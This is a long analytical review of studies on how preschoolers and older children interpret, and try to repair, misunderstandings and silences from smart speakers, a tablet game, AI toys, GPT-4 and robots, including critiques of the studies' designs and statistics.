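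The experiment had little chance of detecting such an effect. Only 52 of the children had two or more speakers at home. If half of them saw the speaker version and their ages were evenly spread, only about nine of those who saw it were seven or eight years old. Owning two or more speakers is also a rough measure of the relevant experience. A family might own speakers from rival companies that don't share information with each other. Even if the speakers are linked, a child learns about the link only if she tells one of them something and then hears it from another, which probably doesn't happen often.

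The experiment also does not show that children treat speakers *exactly* like people. It found no clear difference, but with roughly 65 children in each condition, it could have missed a moderate one. If 80% of children chose "Wheels" for the women and 60% chose it for the speakers, a study would need about 80 children in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to detect it in five-year-olds alone.

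### A separate mind or a separate memory

Dietz and colleagues conclude that children first make sense of talking machines by using what they know about agents (beings that perceive, think and act). This is plausible, since many preschoolers say in interviews that a smart speaker thinks or has feelings. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) goes a little further, saying the result shows that children "do not consistently distinguish between human and AI minds".

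But the song question tests whether children think information given to one speaker reaches the other, not whether they think the speaker has a mind. If Scotty writes "Wheels" in one notebook and "Spider" in another, a child who opens the first will expect to read "Wheels", even if she doesn't think the notebook believes anything. She could think of smart speakers the same way, as boxes that keep whatever people tell them.

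Here are the answers that four different assumptions would produce:

| What the child assumes | Two women | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Any Paisia will play Scotty's latest favourite | Spider | Spider |
| Each speaker has its own mind | Wheels | Wheels |
| Each speaker is a mindless device with its own memory | Wheels | Wheels |
| The speakers share one memory | Wheels | Spider |

A child who thinks each speaker has its own mind would give the same answers as one who thinks each has its own memory but no mind, so the experiment can't distinguish these beliefs. Similarly, an adult who chose "Spider" might think of the speakers as two terminals for one database or as one mind with two bodies.

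Dietz and colleagues asked adults and children to explain their choices, but the paper doesn't report what they said. Their explanations might have helped show how they thought about the speaker. A child who says "she didn't hear him" is thinking about it differently from one who says "that's the song he put in that one".

I think ignorance about data is at least as good an explanation as belief in a mind. Even much older children often don't know what happens to what they say to a speaker. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) found that most of the primary-school children it studied in Scotland lacked an accurate understanding of privacy and security when using smart speakers at home. Some were also unsure whether the assistants had feelings or agency, so a child can doubt that a speaker has a mind and still not know where its data goes. A four-year-old is unlikely to know more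 about cloud storage than these children did.

### Were the children wrong?

"Spider" is the right answer only if the speakers are linked, which the script never mentions. Two speakers in the same house may use different accounts, in which case the one in the office would still play "Wheels". The shared voice was a clue that they were linked, but the experimenter also stressed that Scotty would talk first to one Paisia and then to the other, which encourages a child to think of two separate things. Adults probably assumed a link because of what they knew about smart speakers. A five-year-old without that knowledge could reason well and still choose "Wheels".

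If the speakers were linked, a child who chose "Wheels" was underestimating the information available to the office speaker. This differs from most of the overattribution described so far. A child can overestimate how well a machine understands her while underestimating its ability to pass on what she says. She might, for example, tell a secret to her bedroom speaker and assume that the kitchen speaker couldn't repeat it. The experiment did not test whether children behave this way.

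### Why three-year-olds need a separate reading

"Spider" is also the answer a child would give if she ignored what each Paisia had heard and named Scotty's latest favourite. Children who fail false-belief tasks make this kind of mistake. A three-year-old who chooses "Spider" for the speakers gives the same answer as most adults, but she may not know that speakers share data.

We can make this more precise. Let *f* be the share of children who choose "Spider" because they don't take account of out-of-date information, and let *k* be the share who do take account of it and also know that the speakers are linked. If we ignore guessing, the share choosing "Spider" is

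- *f* for the women
- *f* + *k* for the speakers

We can learn about *k* only from the difference between the two conditions. If 60% of three-year-olds choose "Spider" for the speakers and 60% also choose it for the women, there is no sign that any of them understand the link. If hardly any five-year-olds choose "Spider" for the women but a fair number choose it for the speakers, that would suggest that some of them understand it.

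A five-year-old who passes standard false-belief tasks and chooses "Wheels" for the speakers has probably kept track of what Scotty told each one, though her answer doesn't show whether she thinks the speakers have minds. A three-year-old who fails those tasks and chooses "Wheels" may just be guessing, since a guess would produce that answer half the time. The average result for ages three to eight combines both kinds of answer. Dietz and colleagues say that children expect separate beliefs "by 5 years of age", but they don't report a separate statistical test for five-year-olds.

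The wording of the story makes the results somewhat uncertain at every age. When Scotty says "actually", he seems to be correcting himself, so a listener could conclude that his favourite song has changed. Anyone who then takes the last question to mean which song Paisia *should* play would choose "Spider", even for the women. Baratgin and colleagues describe this kind of ambiguity, and it might be why some of the adults chose "Spider" for a person.

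### What a better test would vary

The most useful change would be to show children whether the speakers are linked. One group could see Scotty tell the office speaker his dog's name, and then hear the dining-room speaker repeat it. Another group would see the dining-room speaker fail to repeat it. If five-year-olds chose "Spider" only after seeing that the speakers were linked, their usual choice of "Wheels" would probably come from not knowing how the devices work. If they still chose "Wheels" after seeing the link, the case that they think of each speaker as a separate individual would be stronger. A third group could watch the two women talk on the phone between scenes, to check that children of this age can follow information passed from one person to another.

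A researcher could also replace the speakers with two toy buttons that record and play back a message. Children presumably wouldn't think that a button has beliefs. If they made the same predictions for buttons and speakers, the predictions would be poor evidence that they think speakers have minds. The researcher could then ask each child whether the speaker thinks, and see whether those who say yes choose "Wheels" more often.

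Adding a third song would solve the problem with the youngest children. After speaking to both Paisias, Scotty could tell the viewer, where neither speaker can hear, that he now likes "Old MacDonald" best. A child who thinks only about his real favourite would choose "Old MacDonald", one who thinks the speakers have separate memories would choose "Wheels", and one who thinks they share a memory would choose "Spider". Repeating the test with new songs would reduce the effect of lucky guesses.

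In 2023, Dietz and colleagues wrote that they were already running a large-scale extension that included older children and paid attention to the diversity of the sample. It does not seem to have been published, and the news page of Stanford's Social Learning Lab, which worked on the original study, doesn't mention it in entries up to October 2025. Testing older children could show at what age they start giving the adult answer. But the extension won't explain why five-year-olds choose "Wheels" unless it also varies what children know about the link between the speakers.

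## The tablet duck that could not hear: how preschoolers react to silence

A child can often see why her father doesn't answer, for example because he is on the phone, but a machine that fails to pick up her speech may give no sign of the problem. The most detailed evidence on how preschoolers respond comes from an accident in *Why Doesn't It Work?* (Cheng, Yen and colleagues, 2018). The study sent 14 children home with a tablet game for two weeks, but its recording software blocked the microphone that one part of the game needed. The study collected 107 recordings of children saying "quack" to a cartoon duck that could not hear them.

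The team had set out to evaluate *Cookie Monster's Challenge*, a game from Sesame Workshop and PBS Kids meant to train self-control, memory and attention. In its one voice-driven part, a duck walks on and off the screen, and the narrator, Cookie Monster, tells the player to say "quack" when she sees it. If she does, the duck flaps its wings and Cookie Monster says "Quacktastic!" The software accepts almost any sound as a quack, but only while the duck is on the screen.

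Six of the children were aged three, four were aged four, and four were aged five. Each first played for 15 minutes with a parent in the laboratory, where the microphone worked and every family managed to play the duck game. At home, an app recorded five minutes of sound whenever the child started the game, and again at random times. While the app was recording, the duck game received no sound.

Cheng and colleagues describe the duck as intermittently unresponsive, so it presumably worked at other times. This makes the children's persistence less surprising, because a child who has seen quacking work has good reason to try it again, whatever she thinks the duck is.

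### Again, louder, and "Queek!"

The children used three main kinds of repair:

| Repair | What the child did | Share of clips |
|---|---|---:|
| Repetition | Said "quack" many times, with or without pauses | 79% |
| Volume | Changed how loudly she said it, sometimes to a shout | 63% |
| Variation | Changed the word or its pronunciation | 34% |

These percentages add up to far more than 100% because children often combined repairs. At least 42% of the clips must have contained both repetition and a change of volume. All 14 children repeated themselves at some point, and five did so in every clip. The variations included "quaaaaaaaaack", "quack-ack-ack-ack" and "Queek!" When Cookie Monster told one child yet again to say quack out loud, the child shouted, "QUACK OUT LOUD!"

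The percentages describe clips, and the paper doesn't report how many clips came from each child, so a few keen players could have supplied a large share. It also gives no results by age, so we can't tell whether the three-year-olds behaved differently from the five-year-olds.

Children use the same repairs with people, and they get a lot of practice. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which toddlers' first attempts to communicate something to their mothers failed about two-thirds of the time. In another study they cite, children tried again more than 99% of the time when a researcher seemed to misunderstand them.

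The choice of repair can also hint at what the child thinks went wrong. Tomasello and colleagues found in 1984 that toddlers were more likely to repeat themselves to a familiar adult and to rephrase for an unfamiliar one. A mother knows how her child talks, so if she doesn't respond, she probably didn't hear or wasn't paying attention. A stranger may have heard but not understood. Cheng and colleagues suggest that, in the same way, children who repeated "quack" to the duck were treating its silence as a failure of attention, while children who varied the sound were treating it as a failure of understanding.

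This is a lot to infer from a game with only one word, which gives a child little room to rephrase. In the early levels, after several seconds of silence, the duck also held a wing to its ear and Cookie Monster said, "Quick, say quack out loud!" Both suggest that the player should speak up, so some of the children who got louder may have been following instructions. One boy explained to his mother, "You have to say it loudly." He evidently thought that volume mattered, but that doesn't show he thought the duck understood him, since volume also matters with a lamp that switches on when someone claps.

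### Waiting for an answer

The timing gives stronger evidence about attentiveness. Many children said "quack", stopped as if to let the duck respond, and then tried again. They often waited in silence for as long as ten seconds. Cheng and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine anyone waiting that long after clicking a mouse. Across the recordings, children also ignored only two of the game's 91 spoken prompts, even though many children had already failed several times. One child told her mother that quacking hadn't worked, then heard the next prompt, quacked again and sighed.

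A child who pauses for a reply seems to expect one. If she also answers whenever the game speaks, she seems to assume that it is still listening. She would then be overestimating how attentive it is, but only modestly, because she could think the duck was listening without thinking it cared about her.

But the rules of the game could produce the same behaviour. A quack counted only while the duck was on the screen, so a child who understood the rules should have gone quiet when it walked off and quacked when it came back. The researchers had only audio, so they couldn't check whether the pauses matched the duck's absences. The rules can't explain every child's timing, since some children paused at first and then quacked without stopping, but they might explain many of the long waits. The prompts were also instructions in a game about following instructions, so a child could obey them without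 thinking that anyone was listening.

Cheng and colleagues also mention the possibility that the replies were "mindless social scripts". People learn early to respond when someone speaks to them, and they may do it out of habit even when they don't expect it to help. The child who sighed and quacked again fits this description quite well.

A fairly simple experiment could help separate these explanations. The duck could stay on the screen throughout, so that children would have no reason to wait for it to return. Other children could play with a broken sound-activated lamp, to test whether they pause and shout as much with an ordinary object.

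In the recordings, only parents mentioned a possible technical fault. One said, "We need to figure out how to get the microphone working", and another offered to check whether it was on. Cheng and colleagues think that adults may keep the device in mind while children consider only the character in front of them. That is plausible, but a three-year-old may never have heard of a microphone. She might also suspect that the tablet is broken and tap it or turn it over, which would not be clear from a sound recording.

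### How frustrated were they?

Cheng and colleagues heard frustration in only 23% of the clips. In 18 clips the child eventually stopped trying, and in ten of those the child waited calmly for the game to move on. Others were less patient, including one who said, "I don't wanna play this game!"

The 23% is probably an underestimate, because a child who scowled or pushed the tablet away in silence would have counted as not frustrated. It also depends on how listeners judged tone of voice. Two researchers independently coded a random tenth of the clips and agreed well overall, but that was only about 11 clips, of which perhaps two or three contained any frustration.

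More importantly, each failure was short. The player had at most 35 seconds in the early levels and as little as 6 in the later ones before the game moved on to something that worked, so she lost very little by failing. Preschoolers might not stay this calm with a toy that ignored them all afternoon, or with one they had just told something important.

Children asked for help in only six clips. "You say 'quack'," one told a parent, and another whined, "I can't say quack!" The number is low partly because parents, who were present or taking part in 54% of the clips, often started quacking before anyone asked them to.

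Older children in a recent experiment turned to adults more readily. Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Calling for Backup*, asked 59 children aged eight to ten to tell a robot called Simon to fetch the researcher. A hidden operator made Simon answer "Sorry I do not understand" three times in a row. Some children tried saying "please". Most looked confused at first, but after the third failure frustration was the most common emotion, and many were looking around for the researcher or had stopped talking to the robot.

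The two situations were too different to show that children learn to seek help as they get older. The eight- to ten-year-olds' task was to get the researcher into the room, so looking for her was a direct way to finish it. Simon also said that it had not understood, whereas the duck gave no such sign. The older children's ratings of the robot, including how much they trusted it, did not change significantly after the failures. This suggests that a child can be annoyed by a breakdown without thinking worse of the machine, at least when the episode lasts about half a minute.

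### "Why can't you say it?"

When parents noticed the problem, they tried to work out whether the child or the game was at fault. Cheng and colleagues sort what they did into four stages:

1. *Suggesting.* The parent tells the child what to try, for example "Keep going, try again."
2. *Intervening.* The parent quacks at the tablet too.
3. *Resigning.* The parent runs out of ideas. One asked in exasperation, "What does that duck want?"
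4. *Pronouncing.* The parent declares the game broken, as in "The duck one's just not gonna work."

Parents didn't always go through these responses in order. One mother quacked, admitted she didn't know what was wrong, told her child to try once more, quacked again and finally said she didn't think the sound worked. Over the two weeks, though, parents became more likely to give up or declare the game broken as they got used to the fault.

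In the first stage, parents can put the blame on the child. Telling her to try again assumes that she can fix the problem, and some parents were more explicit. One asked, "Why can't you say it?" Others corrected their children's pronunciation, although the software would have accepted almost any noise. By the third stage, parents had usually changed their minds and were saying things like "That's a good quack!"

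Overattribution could make this worse. A child who assumes that the duck hears everything may well blame her own speech when it doesn't respond. The child who whined "I can't say quack!" may have drawn this conclusion, though she may only have wanted her parent to take over. Cheng and colleagues did not ask the children whose fault they thought it was.

A parent who says the game is broken gives the child another explanation for the silence. Cheng and colleagues write in their introduction that children gave up only when parents judged the conversation beyond repair, and a University of Washington news story about the study repeats this claim. The evidence for "only" looks weak. They don't report how many of the 18 clips in which a child gave up included a parent saying this, and no parent seems to have been present in nearly half of all the clips. Still, many children probably believed a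 parent who told them the game was broken.

The same four stages might not appear in other homes. Eleven of the 14 children were white and the other three were of mixed race, most of the families were middle-class, and all spoke English. The researchers also did not ask whether the families had used voice assistants before, and parents used to repeating themselves to Alexa might have suspected sooner that the machine was at fault.

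### When the machine answers, but vaguely

Silence is only one way for a voice assistant to fail. Beneteau and colleagues (2019) studied ten families with children as they tried an Amazon Echo Dot for four weeks. None of the families had owned a smart speaker before, and all ten had communication breakdowns with the device. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let’s Work on Your Communication Skills*, Erin Beneteau, a speech-language pathologist, explains why the form of the failed reply matters. Alexa often gave a neutral response such as "hmmm…I'm not sure". From this, the speaker can tell that Alexa picked up something, which she couldn't tell from the duck's silence. But she can't tell whether she mumbled, used the wrong word or asked for something Alexa can't do.

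A wrong answer can be more useful than silence. When a child said, "Alexa, count in Spanish," Alexa replied that count in Spanish is "contar". An adult can tell from this that Alexa recognized the words but treated them as a request for a translation, and might try "count to ten" next. A preschooler would probably find this harder, since she has to notice that "count" can be taken in two ways.

A four-year-old in the same study had a comprehension problem that no repair would have revealed. Alexa told the child jokes that depended on double meanings, such as one about potatoes with eyes and corn with ears. The child kept asking for jokes throughout the four weeks, but when asked at the end why they were funny, answered, "No, I don't know why."

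Families often repaired breakdowns together, by telling each other what to say or steering the exchange back to the original request. A case from Germany shows how much an adult can contribute. Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, analysed five weeks of Echo Dot logs from nine families new to voice assistants. The 11 children were aged six to eleven, so the study provides no direct evidence about preschoolers. One boy asked Alexa what he could do together with his mum and sister. The software transcribed the question correctly, but Alexa did not respond. A woman, presumably his mother, then asked for events in their city today, and Alexa couldn't answer. She asked what was happening there today and got a definition of "today". She finally succeeded with just "events in" and the name of the city.

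His mother supplied the context he had left out and then removed the words that seemed to be causing the problem. Repeating the question or saying it louder probably would not have helped, because the software had already recognized the words correctly.

Two children in the study, without an adult, repeatedly asked Alexa for the most agile animal in the world. Alexa told them about the most venomous animal, the smartest, the longest and the smallest. The German for "most agile", *gelenkigste*, sounds a bit like the word for "most venomous", *giftigste*, and the software sometimes confused them. The children changed a few words, took turns and raised their voices. They gave up after Alexa replied that it liked seahorses.

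For every 100 requests in these homes, an average of 10.8 breakdowns ended in failure and someone repaired just under two. Families therefore abandoned the request in roughly 85% of breakdowns, including those where nobody tried again. In the duck study, children stopped trying in 17% of the clips. This difference doesn't show that preschoolers are more persistent than school-age children and their parents, because the German figures mix adults with children, and people at home could walk away from Alexa or look up the answer on a phone, while the duck game ended by itself within seconds.

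Families that abandoned more requests were also less satisfied with the device, although this is based on a single rating from the parents in each household. Mavrina and colleagues cite research by Cho and Rader (2020) in which users tended to blame themselves after a vague reply. When Alexa answers "I'm not sure," a child may therefore blame themselves, much like a parent who asks why she can't say it.

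The rate of repetition, the children's most common repair with the duck, roughly halved in the German homes between the first and second parts of the study, for both children and adults. Perhaps the families learned that it rarely worked. But the result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047), and it was the only one of four such tests that did, so it could easily be due to chance. The study found no significant difference between children and adults in their choice of repairs, but with nine families it could have detected only a large one. The logs also leave out anything family members said to each other without addressing Alexa, so they miss most of the advice and reassurance that the duck recordings captured.

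### Silence from a newer toy

Generative AI toys can still go silent, and school-age children try many of the same repairs. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, watched eight children aged six to eleven play with three talking soft toys from the company Curio. A girl the researchers call Nina asked one of the toys to tell her a story and then to continue. It either stayed silent or started over with a line such as "What would you like to do today?" She shook the toy and asked, "Are you awake now?" In another activity, she and two other girls repeatedly asked for a song, held the toy close and spoke louder. When it stayed silent, Nina banged on its head and told it to wake up.

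When Nina asked the toy, "Are you awake now?", she may only have been asking whether it was on, rather than treating it as someone who could doze off, because the adults had taught the children to switch it off by saying "go to sleep". She later concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work." Cheng and colleagues reported diagnoses like this only from parents, not from preschoolers.

A boy in another group told his toy to "go to bed", which it did not recognise as the command to switch off. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". He had more reason to be annoyed than the children with the duck, because his toy kept talking while he tried to stop it.

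## Storytelling with GPT-4 or a person: who repairs a misunderstanding

When a machine mishears a child, it may still answer, and the child then has to notice the mistake and decide whether to correct it. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *I Said Knight, Not Night!*, compared how children aged four to eight handled misunderstandings while making up stories with either GPT-4 or an adult. The children had more communication breakdowns with GPT-4 and tried to repair a smaller share of them. Sometimes they went along with the machine's mistake, which no child did with the adult.

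This looks like evidence against overattribution, because a child who thinks a machine is a good listener should want to correct its misunderstandings. The evidence is not conclusive, because GPT-4 probably also gave children fewer chances to correct it, and a child can expect less understanding from a machine than from a person and still expect too much.

### How the storytelling worked

Li and colleagues recruited 71 children at two public libraries in a Midwestern American city. They randomly assigned 32 to a smart speaker running GPT-4 and 39 to an experimenter who sat next to them. Each child made up two stories with their assigned partner in about 20 minutes. The partner asked who the story was about and where it took place, told the opening, and then asked what the characters felt or did next. After each answer, the partner added a sentence or two and asked for more.

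The researchers divided the recordings into 1,364 turns, about 19 per child. A turn was the partner's question, the child's answer and any feedback from the partner. For each turn, they coded whether something interrupted the flow of conversation and whether the child tried to repair it. They describe the study as work in progress.

Only 28 of the children were four or five years old, and ten of those talked to GPT-4. The paper gives no separate figures for this age group, so the results below mostly describe school-age children.

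### Most of the extra breakdowns were mishearings

There were 105 breakdowns with GPT-4 (3.3 per child) and 74 in the larger group with the adult (1.9 per child). After adjusting for age and language skill, Li and colleagues estimated that the odds of a breakdown in any given turn were about 60% lower with a person.

They sorted the breakdowns by cause. The counts here come from their percentages:

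| Cause of the breakdown | With GPT-4 | With a person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unclear or misheard speech | 69 (66%) | 32 (43%) |
| Wording too complex or ungrammatical | 19 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Missing context | 3 (3%) | 12 (16%) |
| Child distracted or not engaged | 14 (13%) | 18 (24%) |

Mishearings averaged 2.2 per child with GPT-4 and 0.8 with a person. Misunderstandings from all other causes averaged 1.1 per child with either partner. Mishearing therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in misunderstandings between GPT-4 and a person, which fits the high error rates of speech recognition for young children.

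GPT-4 had fewer breakdowns from missing context than the adult, although it could not see the child or what she was holding. It may have had fewer because it didn't stop when something was unclear. One child told the adult that the main character should be a bus, meaning a goldfish bus from a cartoon. The adult looked confused and said "A bus?", and the child explained. GPT-4 would probably have started a story about an ordinary bus, and unless the child objected, a coder might have seen no interruption.

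### What the children did about it

The paper lists 45 repairs with GPT-4 and 58 with a person:

| What the child did | With GPT-4 | With a person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeated the original words | 4 (9%) | 30 (52%) |
| Corrected the partner | 8 (18%) | 14 (24%) |
| Asked for clarification or showed confusion | 24 (53%) | 14 (24%) |
| Went along with the partner's mistake | 9 (20%) | 0 |

Children repaired 43% of their communication breakdowns with GPT-4 (45 of 105) and 78% with a person (58 of 74), assuming each repaired breakdown has one coded strategy.

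The gap is wider for repairs in which the child tells the partner what they said. Children repeated themselves or corrected the partner in 12 of 105 breakdowns (11%) with GPT-4, compared with 44 of 74 (59%) with a person. When GPT-4 turned "read a book" into a beetle bug in a book, one child objected, "I didn't say beetle bug".

The most common response to GPT-4 was to ask for clarification, a category that includes puzzled looks, which a person can respond to but a smart speaker can't see. It also includes cases where GPT-4 made no sense. GPT-4 asked one child how the characters would "estimate the time state by subtracting the obstacle of the bear's territory", a question that would also have confused an adult. The child said, "I cannot understand the question."

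### Why the model gives an odds ratio of 20

The odds of repair are the number of repaired breakdowns divided by the number left unrepaired. They were 45/60, or 0.75, with GPT-4 and 58/16, or about 3.6, with a person, for a raw odds ratio of about 4.8. But the paper's model has a coefficient of 3.02 for having a human partner, which would be an odds ratio of about 20 (exp(3.02)).

Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. The raw ratio pools all the breakdowns, while the model estimates how much the odds would change for a child with a given tendency to repair. The 44 children who had any breakdowns varied a lot in this tendency (a standard deviation of 1.33 on the model's log-odds scale), and pooling children who vary makes the ratio smaller.

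Suppose that half the children are reluctant to repair and half are keen, with roughly the spread that Li and colleagues found, and that a human partner multiplies every child's odds by 20:

| | Repairs with GPT-4 | Repairs with a person | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reluctant child | 17% | 80% | 20 |
| Keen child | 74% | 98% | 20 |
| Both together | 46% | 89% | 10 |

The keen child already repairs most breakdowns with GPT-4, so multiplying her odds by 20 adds only 24 percentage points. The pooled percentages therefore change less than each child's odds ratio would suggest. A standard approximation gives a similar answer. Dividing the coefficient by √(1 + 0.346 × 1.33²), or about 1.27, gives a pooled odds ratio of about 11.

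That explains much of the gap between 20 and 4.8, but not all of it. The model also adjusts for age and language skill, and a few children with many breakdowns can strongly influence the raw count. The estimate of 20 is also very imprecise. Its standard error of 0.86 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 110, which includes the raw ratio. The study is good evidence that children repaired more with a person, but we can't tell from it whether the odds were five or fifty times higher.

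### A person who says "A bus?" invites a repair

Li and colleagues think the difference probably comes from what children believe about AI or expect from it. They also wonder whether it resembles the way adults more readily accommodate speech errors by people they see as outsiders. Both ideas are plausible, but the two partners also behaved differently after a misunderstanding.

When the adult said "A bus?" and looked confused, the obvious response was to explain. Some of the 30 repetitions with a person may have been responses to questions or looks like this. GPT-4 often treated the wrong words as correct and built the next part of the story on them. When one child said "they will", pronouncing it "ay will", GPT-4 added a mysterious will to the story, with questions about who had left it and what secrets it held. The child just said "Yeah..." To repair the misunderstanding, the child would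 have had to work out what had gone wrong, wait for the speaker to finish, and then go back to a sentence from before the will appeared.

Another child named a character Redco, and GPT-4 introduced a zebra called Greco L. Heaven. The child called out "Redco" during the story. A person would probably have stopped, but a smart speaker often can't hear a correction while it is talking.

A fairer comparison would have both partners make the same mistakes in the same way. If the adult had also continued confidently with a story about a will, more children might have left the mistake uncorrected. Or they might have laughed and protested, because they would have known the adult could do better.

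### Going along with a yellow hat

In one of the nine cases where a child went along with a misunderstanding, the child said "Perhaps", which GPT-4 mistook for "a hat". It asked what kind of hat it was and what colour. The child smiled awkwardly and said, "Yellow."

The smile suggests that this child noticed the mistake. The evidence is clearer in another case, where a child said that someone with a name like Clinton steals, and GPT-4 replied that Plankton was playing tricks again. The child laughed, told the researcher "He said Plankton", and then described how the thief sneaks up on people cooking over a fire. This child had noticed the mistake, found it funny, and perhaps thought that Plankton improved the story.

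Going along with a misunderstanding matters little in a made-up story, where a yellow hat works as well as anything else. It would matter more if the child had said that her tummy hurt. We can't tell from the nine cases what children would do then.

A child who goes along with a misunderstanding may also believe the machine. She might assume that GPT-4 heard correctly and that she said the wrong thing, or she might not remember her exact words. That would be overattribution, but it could look like polite indifference to an observer. The child who said "Yeah..." to the mysterious will might have been bored, confused or convinced. Li and colleagues say that collecting more data after the sessions could help separate these motives.

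Going along with a misunderstanding may not count as repair, since the misunderstanding remains. Without those nine cases, children repaired 34% of their breakdowns with GPT-4, and the raw odds ratio rises from 4.8 to about 7.

### Children who said that trees think

Li and colleagues also measured mind perception with the child form of the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire. Its questions cover animals, technologies and nature, such as "Does a cheetah have feelings?", "Does a robot know what it is?" and "Does a tree think for itself?" A child who says yes is then asked how much. The score measures a child's general tendency to see minds in things that aren't human, not what the child thought about the smart speaker in the study.

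Children with higher scores were more likely to attempt repairs (*p* = 0.028). Each extra point was associated with about 10% higher odds of attempting a repair, although the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase to about 22%.

The paper's test doesn't support the claim in its abstract that this trend was "more pronounced when children interacted with AI". The interaction between mind perception and partner was not significant (*p* = 0.391), and Li and colleagues conclude in their results that the effect was consistent across partners. The trend could still look stronger with AI on a graph, because the same increase in odds produces a larger increase in percentage points for children who repair about half of their breakdowns than for children who already repair most of them. The study was too small to rule out a real difference in either direction.

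If children repair misunderstandings because they think the machine has a mind, mind perception should predict repair more strongly with GPT-4 than with an adult, since every child presumably thinks adults have minds. A similar trend with both partners suggests a more general cause. Children who are sociable or eager to please might say yes to more questions about trees and robots and also try harder to keep any conversation going, so the yes-bias that complicates interviews with preschoolers could also produce this correlation.

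### The same Sila, introduced as a machine or a person

In *How children speak with their voice assistant Sila*, Gampe, Zahner-Ritter and colleagues (2023) had children aged five to six play a treasure-hunt game with a partner called Sila, who was introduced to some as a voice assistant and to others as a human. After staged misunderstandings, children who thought Sila was a voice assistant were less likely to continue the conversation than those who thought she was human.

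An earlier poster by two of the researchers, *Differences between human- and robot- directed speech and communication?* (Gampe and Zahner-Ritter, 2021), covers 50 children with an average age of about five years and ten months, half in each group. Those with the voice assistant did less grounding, or showing a partner that you have or haven't understood, for example with "okay" or "what?" When Sila misunderstood them, they also tended to say fewer syllables, speak more slowly and use a lower pitch. Gampe and Zahner-Ritter interpret this as less lively communication, though they call the analysis preliminary.

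This is better evidence than the storytelling study that beliefs about the partner matter, because the errors were staged and children talked to Sila remotely. A five-year-old who thinks she is talking to a machine seems to try less hard to repair the conversation. She may think that the machine can't understand her, that it won't mind if she stops, or that it will probably fail again after failing once.

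Older children may respond by trying harder. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* compared how people spoke to an Amazon Echo and to an experimenter in the room, with matched errors such as "I think I misunderstood". Children aged seven to twelve used a higher pitch with the Echo than with the person, the opposite of what the poster reports for five-year-olds. But the older children were repeating test sentences so the listener could identify a word, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, while the five-year-olds' treasure hunt left more room to lose interest.

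### Saying less to a speaker, but slightly more clearly

The best comparison for preschoolers involves a conversation that mostly went well. In *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 90 children aged three to six, with an average age of 4.8, heard a picture book about three bears in a boat. A person read it to 31 of them and asked nine questions along the way. A Google Home Mini did the same for 33, using a recorded human voice. The other 26 heard a person read the story without questions.

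Children gave longer answers to the person, averaging 4.8 words compared with 4.0 for the speaker. Almost all of this difference came from the three harder questions, such as how the bears had searched for a seashell. Children averaged 7.8 words with the person and 5.8 with the speaker on these questions, compared with 3.2 and 3.1 on the six easier ones. So the children were generally willing to talk to a machine, but they made less effort when a question called for a long answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a person who looks at the child while she thinks may encourage her to say more.

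The children's answers were also slightly clearer with the speaker, scoring 1.93 out of 2 for intelligibility, compared with 1.87 with the person. A score of 2 meant a coder could understand every word, and 1 meant one or two words were unclear. If we ignore the worst answers, about 7 in 100 answers to the speaker contained an unclear word, compared with 13 in 100 to the person. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but it is small, and the coders worked from videos in which they could presumably see whom the child was talking to.

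Children's answers to the speaker were shorter and clearer, but their length probably doesn't explain their clarity, since the correlation between the two was only 0.03. Xu and colleagues suggest that children spoke more carefully because they thought the speaker needed help to understand them. If so, some preschoolers already expect a machine to have trouble understanding them.

It is less clear where they learned this. If it came from being misunderstood by Alexa or Siri at home, children who often used voice assistants should have spoken more clearly to the speaker. Heavy use had practically no relationship with clarity, but Xu and colleagues analyzed both groups together and didn't test separately whether heavy users spoke more clearly to the speaker.

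Children talked less to the speaker than to the person, but they understood the story about as well. They scored 11.7 out of 22 on a comprehension test after reading with the speaker and 11.9 after reading with the person, which was not a significant difference. Those who had heard the story without questions scored 9.6.

### High expectations and disappointment

Children who overestimate what a machine understands may be more frustrated when it fails, because they expected it to succeed. A four-year-old who thinks a robot understands everything will be surprised when it answers a question the child didn't ask, while one who thinks robots often mishear may not mind.

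In 2014, Shahid, Krahmer and Swerts published some evidence for this, but only for children aged eight to twelve. They compared 132 Pakistani and 124 Dutch children who played with a robot called iCat. The Pakistani children expected the robot to have better social abilities than the Dutch children did, and expressed more disappointment when it fell short, for example by failing to understand what they said.

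The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expectations, because children in the two countries differed in other ways. A related study by Shahid, Krahmer and colleagues, *Who is more expressive during child-robot interaction*, found that Pakistani children were much more expressive than Dutch children when playing a card-guessing game with iCat. They may have shown more disappointment partly because they were more expressive in general. Younger children were also more expressive than older ones, so a preschooler's frustration might be easier to see without being stronger.

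Disappointed children don't always give up. The Pakistani children were more disappointed than the Dutch children, but also more motivated and engaged. The five- and six-year-olds who thought Sila was a voice assistant seem to have withdrawn after an error without necessarily being upset. Children with high expectations may keep trying and become frustrated, while those with low expectations may stop early and stay calm. This could help explain why the children in the tablet duck study persisted for so long, although the duck's silence also meant they had no reply to go along with.

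None of these studies ran a direct test, which would measure what preschoolers expect, stage a failure and then record how frustrated they are. A researcher could tell one group of four-year-olds that a toy is very good at listening and another group that it often gets words wrong, then have it mishear both groups in the same way.

### Expecting less than of a person, but still too much

The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* (2024), an essay by a researcher who studies children and AI, argues that even four-year-olds recognise that AI doesn't look, talk or act like a human, and sense that it can't genuinely empathise with them. This fits quite well with the results above, in which children said less to machines, gave up on them sooner and did less to repair misunderstandings.

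This counts against a strong version of overattribution, in which a young child treats a talking machine exactly like a person, but not against the weaker claim that she overestimates the machine. Suppose a child expects her mother to understand 95% of what she says and a smart speaker to understand 80%, but the speaker understands only 60%. She will treat the two differently and still overestimate the speaker by 20 percentage points. Researchers can detect this kind of error only by comparing the child's expectations of the machine with what it can do, rather than comparing how she treats machines and people.

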